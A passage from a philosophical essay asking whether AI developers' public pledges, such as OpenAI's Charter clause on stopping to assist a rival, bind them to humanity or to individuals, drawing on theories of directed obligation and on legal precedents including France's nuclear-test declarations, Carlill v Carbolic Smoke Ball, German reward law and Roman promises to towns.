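A crowd can organise itself, however. The stranded passengers could choose a spokeswoman to accept the $1,000 for all of them. Liberto's proposal might be extended to cases like this. If a builder promises the residents of a new estate a playground, and they form an association six months later and accept, it seems natural to say that he already owed it to them during those six months. If people ever set up a world body with authority over AI, it could perhaps accept OpenAI's old promises in the same way. Until they do, a single promise to humanity gives the whole $82 billion claim to a party that cannot press it, and gives the farmer no claim of his own. He would have to rely on someone else to press the claim, just as a member of the chess club who wants new boards has to ask the committee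 to complain to the shop.

### Who could have released OpenAI

A promisor who no longer wants to be bound can ask the promisee for release. Suppose that OpenAI's clause on stopping and assisting was a promise to humanity, and that OpenAI has now dropped it. Whom should it have asked for release?

If OpenAI made the promise to every person, it needed everyone's consent to be released. When a landlord promises ten tenants that he will repair the lift, one tenant can hold him to it even if the other nine have released him, which seems reasonable if she lives on the top floor. Among billions of people, the same rule makes release practically impossible. If each of 8.2 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, we should expect about eight refusals, and the chance of none would be roughly 1 in 3,600. Even this calculation assumes that infants can consent. Because a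 halt cannot be divided, any one person who refused could hold OpenAI to the entire promise.

A majority vote would be easier to win, but nine tenants cannot vote away the tenth tenant's claim. If 6 billion adults voted and 3.1 billion agreed to release OpenAI, it would still owe the promise to the other 2.9 billion adults and to 2.2 billion children. A majority could release OpenAI from a single promise to humanity as a whole only if humanity made its decisions by majority vote. Members of a chess club accept its voting rules when they join, but people have not agreed to any such rules for humanity. OpenAI could not solve this problem by organising the vote itself, because a promisor has no authority to decide what counts as the promisee's consent.

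Jonker describes two worries that the legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell has raised about rights with too many holders. Each holder loses control over the person who owes the duty, and that person loses guidance because he can't tell what all the holders want. He lacks guidance even if they agree, since he would find it very hard to establish that they do. OpenAI, for example, might sincerely believe that almost everyone would now prefer it to keep competing, but have no way to check.

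Governments might consent on their citizens' behalf. They sign treaties that bind even citizens who oppose them, and attorneys general have already negotiated with OpenAI in the public's name. But a government usually can't release people from promises made to its citizens. If a man promises his sister a lift to the airport, their government may close the road, but it can't release him from the promise on her behalf. A government may also have its own interests. If it hoped to benefit from OpenAI's lead in a race, it might be eager to release OpenAI from a promise to stop racing, while people in other countries bore much of the danger. Consent from all 193 members of the United Nations would avoid some of this favouritism, though many of those governments were not freely elected. Such consent would be better evidence of release from a single promise to humanity than from billions of separate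 promises to individuals.

A developer can reserve a power to revise its promise, as Anthropic did, so that it doesn't have to ask anyone for release. The effect of such a power depends on its terms. A company that may cancel only after a year's notice, for example, has bound itself for a year. De Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, gives an example of an exception that is part of the promise. His wife promises not to interrupt him while he prepares a lecture unless a friend arrives. When the friend arrives, the promise gives her no reason to keep quiet, and she owes him no explanation for knocking. If Anthropic revised its promise as the policy allowed, it was in the same position as the wife.

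OpenAI could also have named someone, such as an independent panel, who could release it from its pledge. Everyone would then have known the terms from the start. On the will theory, though, the panel would hold the right, and humanity would again be only a beneficiary.

Release is much simpler if OpenAI made its promise to the rival. If people can make promises to whoever will fit a description, OpenAI could have made its promise to whichever project comes close to AGI first and takes safety seriously. That project could accept OpenAI's help or tell it to go on competing, and the farmer would have no say.

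### Whether a promise must be waivable

If nobody can release OpenAI from its commitment, the commitment may be closer to a vow than to a promise. If promisees gain authority, as Hart thought, it's hard to see what authority people have when they can only watch whether OpenAI keeps its commitment.

However, a promise may still bind after everyone who could waive it has died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a much-discussed case in which someone makes a promise on a desert island to a person who then dies, with no other witness. Philosophers disagree about whether the survivor is still bound. Even if he is, the dying man could have released him, whereas humanity as a body has never had that power.

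De Kenessey holds that many directed obligations, but possibly not all, can be waived, and he ranks waivability as the least important of the features he lists. He puts more weight on the kind of reason the obligation provides. A promisor has a reason to perform even if performing would not produce the best outcome, and a promisor who fails to perform owes an explanation and often compensation. A commitment to humanity could have these features even if nobody could cancel it.

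Release is easier to explain if the pledge is a separate promise to each person. Each person can then waive their own claim once they know about it, even though nobody can waive all the claims. This is odd, but no odder than a company selling shares to so many people that it can never buy them all back. A single promise to humanity as an unorganised group looks more like a vow, because nobody can waive it.

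Even without release, a promise does not always have to be kept. Salice and Massin explain that, for both Gilbert and Reinach, a promise always creates an obligation, but other obligations can outweigh it. De Kenessey uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. In a variation De Kenessey adds, the owner refuses permission over a walkie-talkie. The hiker may still stay, but the owner keeps the property right, so the hiker owes the owner an explanation and the price of the furniture.

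OpenAI might similarly have good reason to break its promise if the rival it had promised to assist turned out to be planning a coup. It would then owe the promisees an explanation, which it could publish, and perhaps some compensation. Merely hoping to win would not be a good reason to keep competing.

### Being owed something without being able to demand it

The farmer does not know that there is anything to demand of a developer, and humanity as a body cannot demand anything. Neither, then, seems able to demand that a developer keep its word, even if making that demand does not require the power to release the developer. Whether the developer can still wrong them depends on what being owed something involves.

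For Gilbert, the answer is no. In her response to Frances Kamm, Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, argues that a duty to someone simply is that person's standing to demand the action. Most philosophers, she thinks, build such a duty from an ordinary duty plus some further fact, for example that it serves the person's interests. She regards this as an unproved assumption. She also distinguishes demanding from complaining and blaming. So if humanity really has no standing to demand performance, a developer may deserve criticism for abandoning its pledge, but it owed humanity nothing in her sense. (Standing is a matter of authority, so a person who has it but is asleep or gagged does not lose it. The farmer's ignorance alone would not settle his case.)

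Jonker puts less weight on demands. In *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, he argues that when someone fails in a duty, the person who was owed it is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and the only one who can forgive the failure. Other people may also demand that the duty be performed, so the ability to demand it cannot distinguish the person who is owed it. Jonker thinks people have an interest in recognition, and that an apology gives them a form of it that comes as close as possible to undoing the wrong.

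This theory suits a promise to each person quite well. If the developer kept the $82 billion and later regretted doing so, it could apologise publicly and pay everyone the $10 late. The farmer could forgive it or not, even if he first learned of the fund from the apology. The child who was five could do the same when she grew up. An apology to humanity as a body would be much stranger, since nobody could accept it. But Jonker doesn't think people can be wronged unless they had a claim. In his later paper he defends the view that claims pair with duties owed to someone, and with wrongs, provided we describe both sides at the same level of abstraction.

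Cornell thinks that a person can be wronged without having a right violated. In an example that Jonker discusses, a man lies to a customer that a bridge has reopened, and a colleague overhears. Later that day the colleague has an asthma attack, heads for hospital over the bridge and finds it closed. Cornell thinks that the liar has wronged her but has not violated any right, because otherwise everybody who might have overheard him would also need a right. Jonker is undecided. The liar may have had a duty not to mislead people who he could foresee would rely on him, in which case the colleague had a matching right.

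If OpenAI made its promise only to a future rival, people who read the Charter were in a way overhearing it. On Cornell's view, an insincere promise might have wronged those who suffered by relying on it, even if they had no right to have OpenAI keep it. That would not help the farmer, who did not rely on the promise.

De Kenessey thinks the phrase "obligated to" covers two relations. In the constraint relation, one person's right gives another a reason to act or refrain, as the cabin owner's right does. In the accountability relation, one person may fittingly demand something of another, resent his failure to do it and decide whether to forgive him. A promise usually creates both relations, but one can exist without the other. De Kenessey owes his mother a phone call on her birthday even if he never promised one. She doesn't have the kind of right to the call that she has over her diary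 or her property, but she can resent him for forgetting it. A swimmer in trouble can likewise resent a bystander who won't throw her a life preserver.

People could therefore hold a developer accountable for refusing them an enormous benefit that would cost it little, even if its pledge had given them no promissory right. But de Kenessey's accountability relation includes a warrant to demand, so people wronged in this way can also demand something. He leaves someone with a right but no warrant to demand performance only when a breach is justified, as in the cabin case. The hiker infringes the owner's right, but de Kenessey would not say that the owner may resent it. If OpenAI broke its promise to people for excellent reasons, they would be in a similar position, and they would hardly think it had wronged them in the way that matters most.

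In *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, Attie-Picker (2023) distinguishes an obligation to someone from that person's entitlement, which gives her the authority to decide the matter and so to demand what she is entitled to. In one of his examples, a married couple have agreed that the wife cooks on Tuesdays. One Tuesday she calls from the hospital where she works to say there is an emergency, and asks her husband to make dinner. She can't order him to, because it is his evening off. But if he refuses because he wants a nap, she can reasonably resent it and expect an apology. Attie-Picker concludes that he had an obligation to her even though she had no entitlement.

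Attie-Picker finds support in how people respond when they get what they asked for. On Monday, when it is the husband's turn, the wife's thanks are little more than good manners. On Tuesday she is grateful, because he has given her something she was not entitled to. Some philosophers would say that refusing on Tuesday is bad but permissible. Attie-Picker replies that if her resentment, his guilt and an apology are all appropriate, calling the refusal "permissible" means little.

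On this view, a developer could wrong people who had no authority to demand anything from it. Suppose it had grown rich from a technology that endangered everyone, and let $82 billion sit idle when $10 would have fed a family for several days. People could blame it and ask it to justify itself without claiming that the money was theirs. They would have to do this as individuals, since humanity as a body cannot resent a company or accept an apology. The case would also be weaker than Attie-Picker's example of a hungry man who asks a passer-by for a sandwich that the passer-by doesn't plan to eat, because part of the cruelty there is in refusing a direct request, and most people haven't asked the developer for anything.

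Attie-Picker accepts that promises create entitlements. If the developer's pledge was a promise to the farmer, he was entitled to his $10 and could demand it once he found out. Attie-Picker's distinction therefore helps only if the pledge was not a promise to him. The developer could then weigh the farmer's interests against its own plans, as the husband may on Tuesday but not on Monday. It would wrong the farmer only if it refused without adequate justification.

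## How law treats pledges made to the public at large

In 1974 an international court held France to a pledge that no other country had accepted. Courts and lawmakers have also dealt with companies that advertise a reward to anyone who qualifies, and with rich Romans who promised their towns new buildings. They had to decide who could demand that such a pledge be kept and what exactly that person could demand, so these cases are a practical test of the doubts about developers' pledges.

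### France and the nuclear tests

In most years between 1966 and 1974, France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere at its test centre in French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. Australia complained that fallout was landing on its territory, and France answered that the amount was negligible (International Court of Justice, 1974, judgment on Australia's case). Australia and New Zealand each sued France in 1973. France refused to take part and kept testing, despite the court's interim order to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia.

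In June 1974, while the case was still open, the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. In a note to New Zealand, France added that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", which New Zealand read as an escape clause. In July the president told a press conference that he had made it clear this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had not added "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

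In New Zealand's case, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements, taken together, bound France. A state that publicly declares what it will do, and intends the declaration to bind it, must act accordingly. Other states need not give anything in return, and no "subsequent acceptance of the declaration, nor even any reply or reaction" is required. The judges inferred France's intention from its words and the circumstances, and said that courts should read such statements narrowly because they limit a state's freedom. They based the duty to comply on good faith. France had to assume that other states might rely on what it said, so interested states could require it to keep its word. It had not kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

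Australia's attorney general told the court that France's June announcement was not "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking", and as late as November New Zealand's prime minister complained that France had left itself the option of more tests. The judges replied that they had to form their own view of what France meant. Because France had not assured either government, it would have owed them very little under Scanlon's Principle F. The court's position is closer to Encarnacion's revision.

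France was also bound only by what it had declared. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand went back to the court, which dismissed its request because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

The judges described the French statements as an undertaking to "the international community", which sounds a little like a pledge to humanity. But only states can bring cases to this court, so a fisherman in New Zealand who worried about fallout depended on his government to complain for him. A fisherman in French Polynesia couldn't rely on his government in the same way, because it was France, which was testing the bombs.

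### The Guiding Principles of 2006

The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body that helps codify international law, turned this reasoning into ten Guiding Principles on states' unilateral declarations. A state may address a declaration to one state, to several, or to the international community as a whole. One of the commission's examples is Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal, which it interprets as addressed to everyone, including states that had never signed the canal treaty. A declaration creates an obligation only if its terms are "clear and specific", and if the scope of the obligation is in doubt, the narrower interpretation applies.

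Other states' reactions help to show what legal effect a declaration has, though it can be binding without their acceptance. In 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons, made statements to states without nuclear weapons. Those states doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission thought the wording supported their doubts.

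The commission admits in its preamble that it is often hard to tell whether a state is bound by the intent it expressed or by the expectations it raised. Owens and Scanlon disagree on the same question. The commission left it open and limited its principles to formal declarations that a state makes intending to bind itself.

Under the ninth principle, a state's declaration cannot impose obligations on others unless they clearly accept them. This addresses the worry, raised by Gilbert's theory, that people who receive a pledge might come to owe the pledger something. If the same rule applied to companies, a member of parliament could hold OpenAI to its Charter and still vote to ban AGI, because she would not have accepted any obligation to OpenAI.

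A state may withdraw a declaration, but not arbitrarily. The commission lists three things to consider: any terms in the declaration about withdrawing it, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

### Declarations that did not bind

The court has refused to extend the rule to looser statements. In 1975 a commission of African states was trying to mediate a border dispute between Mali and Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. Mali's president told a French news agency that his government would comply even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this remark bound Mali to accept the commission's proposals. Mali dismissed the remark as "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

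A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) found that Mali had not bound itself by its declaration. The judges said they had to show "even greater caution" with a declaration directed to no particular recipient. They also asked whether the state could have bound itself in a more ordinary way. France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its position that its nuclear tests were lawful, so a public declaration was the only way open to it. Mali could have signed an agreement with its neighbour. The chamber also cited an earlier decision about a list of objectives that Nicaragua's revolutionary junta had sent to the Organization of American States. The court had found no sign in the list that Nicaragua meant to bind itself legally.

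Bolivia, which has no coast, argued that Chile had, over many decades, bound itself to negotiate Bolivia's access to the Pacific. Chile had declared that it was willing "to seek that Bolivia acquire its own outlet to the ...". In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), the International Court of Justice held that Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate but had not undertaken to do so. Bolivia also relied on Chile's silence after Bolivian statements about such negotiations, but the Court answered that silence counts only when the other side's conduct calls for a response.

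### Rewards for anyone who qualifies

Private individuals and companies make pledges to the public too, most often by offering rewards. During an influenza epidemic in the 1890s, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company sold a device that it claimed would prevent the disease. Australian Contract Law's *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* quotes the company's advertisement, which promised £100 to "any person who contracts the increasing epidemic influenza" after using the ball three times daily. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co*, users had to do this for two weeks, following the printed directions. Louisa Carlill did so, caught influenza and asked for the £100.

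The company replied that it had made no offer to anyone in particular and that its advertisement was "mere puff". The Court of Appeal ruled against it in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided in December 1892 and reported in 1893. The University of London's *A Classic Case Reviewed (Contract Law)* (2014) explains that Lord Justice Bowen found the words clear enough to be an offer and thought people were free to make extravagant offers. The company had also weakened its case by advertising a £1,000 bank deposit as proof of its sincerity.

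The company had made an offer to all the world, but it had a contract only with people who met the conditions. Someone who read the advertisement and bought nothing had no claim, and neither did a customer who stayed healthy. Carlill did not have to write to the company to accept, because she accepted by using the ball as directed. Her use of the ball was also consideration, meaning something given in return for a promise, which English courts usually require before they will enforce one. The company objected that it had set no time limit and could not have meant to pay people who fell ill years later. This did not affect Carlill's claim, because she caught influenza while still using the ball.

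German law makes a public promise of a reward binding without a contract. Under section 657 of the Civil Code, anyone who publicly promises a reward for an act must pay whoever performs it, even if that person did not act for the sake of the reward. If a man puts up posters offering €200 for the return of his dog, a woman who reads the address on its collar and brings it home can claim the money without having seen a poster. In England, she would generally need to have known about the offer when she acted.

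Under the sections that follow, the man may revoke his promise until someone has performed the act, but only by announcing the revocation the same way he announced the reward or by telling someone directly. He can give up this right in the notice, and the law presumes he has if he sets a deadline for the act. If several people perform the act one after another, the first gets the reward.

Legal systems can therefore give a claim to someone who has neither accepted a pledge nor heard of it, which most philosophers of promising would not allow. But the woman who returned the dog did something that distinguishes her from everyone else, and the owner benefited by getting his dog back.

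### Scots promises and Roman towns

In Scotland a person can bind himself legally by making a promise, even if the other party neither accepts it nor gives anything in return, though that party may reject it. Lord Stair, who set out the principles of Scots law in the seventeenth century, distinguished such promises from offers, which do need acceptance. A Scottish seller who promises to keep an offer open until Friday must do so, while an English seller can usually withdraw it on Wednesday unless the buyer has paid to keep it open. Scottish courts look for a clear intention to be legally bound, and a gratuitous promise made outside business must be in writing.

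*The Conceptual Foundations of Contract Formation* assumes that a contract needs the assent of both parties, so on its account a right arising from a promise alone is not contractual. In *Promises and Contract Law*, Hogg thinks that unilateral promises explain some voluntary obligations better than contracts do. In his view, companies can make promises, and the words "commit" and "pledge" can both make a promise in the right context, while "I will" is ambiguous.

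Roman law did not usually enforce one-sided promises, but it made an exception for promises to a town. The Digest, Justinian's sixth-century collection of legal writings, distinguishes an agreement between two parties from a *pollicitatio*, a promise by the offeror alone. A man who promised his town a building in return for public office, or help after a fire or earthquake, had to keep his promise. Someone who promised without such a reason had to finish the work only if he had begun it. The town could enforce these obligations, but individual citizens had no claim of their own.

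| Pledge | Who may claim | What fixes the content | What the other side must do | Who may revoke or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's declaration | Interested states | The public statements, read narrowly | Nothing | France, but not arbitrarily |
| English advertisement | Anyone who meets the conditions | The advertisement, read as an ordinary reader would | Meet the conditions, normally knowing of the offer | The advertiser, generally until someone begins to perform |
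| German reward | Whoever performs the act | The public notice | Perform the act, even without knowing of the reward | The promisor until then, unless he has given up the right |
| Scots promise | The person promised | The words of the promise | Nothing | The person promised; the promisor only if he reserved the power |
| Roman promise to a town | The town | The words of the promise | Nothing, but the promisor needed a good reason or had to have begun | The promisor, only if he had no such reason and had not begun |

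### The same questions for a developer's pledge

Nobody wrote these rules with AI developers in mind, and the international ones apply only to states. But we can ask the four questions in the table about OpenAI's Charter as easily as about a reward offered for a lost dog.

The English and German rules on rewards give the public least, because OpenAI's clause on stopping and assisting names no act by which a member of the public could earn the benefit. If OpenAI instead offered $10,000 to anyone who found a dangerous flaw in one of its models, a student in Lima who found one could claim the money. Even the engineer who took a worse-paid job because she believed the clause is not in Carlill's position, since OpenAI never offered to stop competing in return for people working there.

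Neither a Scots promise nor a declaration like France's requires any act from the public, so under those rules more depends on OpenAI's intention. The Charter's "we commit" is much firmer than Chile's willingness to hear proposals. But the mission sentence resembles the Nicaraguan junta's list of objectives, and most of Altman's *Our principles* is closer to Chile's statements than to France's.

OpenAI could borrow Chile's argument that a party's intention to be bound must be manifest when the stakes are highest. Giving up the lead in a race to AGI would be an enormous sacrifice, and a court would hesitate to infer a commitment to do so from a few lines on a website. A narrow reading would probably bind OpenAI only if the company accepted that a rival met every condition.

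The comparison between France and Mali supports both sides. OpenAI could not have signed an agreement with everybody on earth, so it could bind itself to humanity only by a public declaration. But it could have signed an agreement with a government or with other developers, as Mali could have with its neighbour. It also left the details of stopping and assisting to agreements with the rival, which suggests it may have expected its legal obligations to begin with those agreements.

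If the clause did bind OpenAI, the French case suggests who could claim under it. Interested states could hold France to its word, so by analogy anyone whom a race to AGI would endanger could hold OpenAI to the clause. That would include the farmer who has never heard of OpenAI, since France's obligation did not depend on every government having read the president's remarks. The French defence minister pointed out that governments France had not officially informed could find out from the press. But a government has diplomats who follow the news, and it can go to court when it learns something that matters to it. The farmer has neither advantage, so it is harder to treat him as an addressee who just hasn't heard about the pledge yet.

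Anthropic's plan to commit 5% of its shares to a public fund is more like a benefactor's promise to a Roman town, because it concerns a measurable gift for public purposes. A Roman lawyer would have asked whether Anthropic had begun to transfer the shares and which town was to receive them. The recipient mattered because a town had magistrates who could demand that a benefactor finish the baths he had promised, while humanity has no such officials.

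The rules on revocation apply quite differently to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the International Law Commission's first consideration, Anthropic had a good case for dropping its pledge to pause, because its policy allowed for revision. Citing its competitors' progress as a fundamental change in circumstances would be a weaker argument. The commission takes that test from the law of treaties, where it does not normally cover changes the parties foresaw, and Anthropic's policy had warned that other developers might not adopt similar commitments. People's reliance on the pledge would also count against Anthropic.

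OpenAI reserved no power to revoke its clause. It could hardly call a race between developers an unforeseen change, since the clause is about such a race. It might have a better argument that few people had relied on the clause. The German rule would also require OpenAI to announce any revocation as publicly as it had announced the commitment, so leaving the clause out of *Our principles* while keeping the Charter on its website would not be enough. Anthropic met this standard when it published the new version of its policy.

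### Whether legal rules show anything about morality

A sceptic can object that judges and lawmakers have purposes of their own. English courts refuse to enforce many promises that people ought to keep, such as a promise to help a friend move house, and legislatures create duties that nobody would have without a statute. The court's own difficulties may also have influenced the French judgments. *Word Made Law*, a journal article on the judgments, observes that the court chose not to address whether the tests were illegal, and that a ruling against nuclear powers might well have been ignored. By finding that France had bound itself, the judges could close New Zealand's case, by nine votes to six, without ruling on the tests' legality. If this was their motive, the judgment is weak evidence that France morally owed other states anything.

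*The Conceptual Foundations of Contract Formation* distinguishes duties that come from an agreement from duties that the law imposes because an agreement was made. When two people agree on a sale, the seller's duty to deliver comes from their agreement, while the duty to pay sales tax comes from tax law, even though it also depends on the sale. The sceptic can sharpen the objection by applying this distinction to the reward for the dog. The owner put up the posters, but his duty to pay a woman who had never seen them came from section 657. If that is right, a company that publishes a pledge where no such law exists has created no duty.

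Legal examples can show that a pledge to the public is coherent, even if they cannot show that it binds morally. Even before anyone has started looking, the owner who promised a reward for his lost dog is bound to whoever brings it back, though he can revoke the promise. Scottish business people have used unaccepted promises for centuries without confusion. These examples answer the objections that nobody can owe a duty to a class of people he cannot name and that a promise without acceptance makes no sense. Someone who still thinks a developer cannot owe anything to people who never replied to its pledge needs a moral reason.

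Coherence alone does not give the public a claim. Ronquist objects to Raz that a power might be intelligible and very useful in a society where nobody yet has it, and the same objection applies here. The German finder and the Roman town could rely on rules already in force when the promise was made, and on courts or officials who could settle disputes over what the promisor had said. Readers of the Charter have no comparable rule and no judge to tell them whether a rival is "value-aligned".

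What the law can show beyond the coherence of such pledges depends on what promising is. Hogg treats promising as an institution that people created and whose limits they can set, though he acknowledges that natural lawyers, and philosophers such as Reinach, think it has a nature of its own. If Hogg is right, the rules a society has long followed are some evidence of what its members count as a promise. On Reinach's view, those rules are only opinions about promising, though unusually well-tested ones.

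The judges in the French cases also reasoned that a state should not be free to take back at will public statements that others may rely on. This reason applies outside law too. It is close to Shiffrin's point about inviting trust, and like hers it helps people who could have read a company's commitments more than those who could not. But even in international law, where pledges to everyone have had the most success, judges treat the lack of a particular recipient as a reason to doubt that the speaker meant to be bound.
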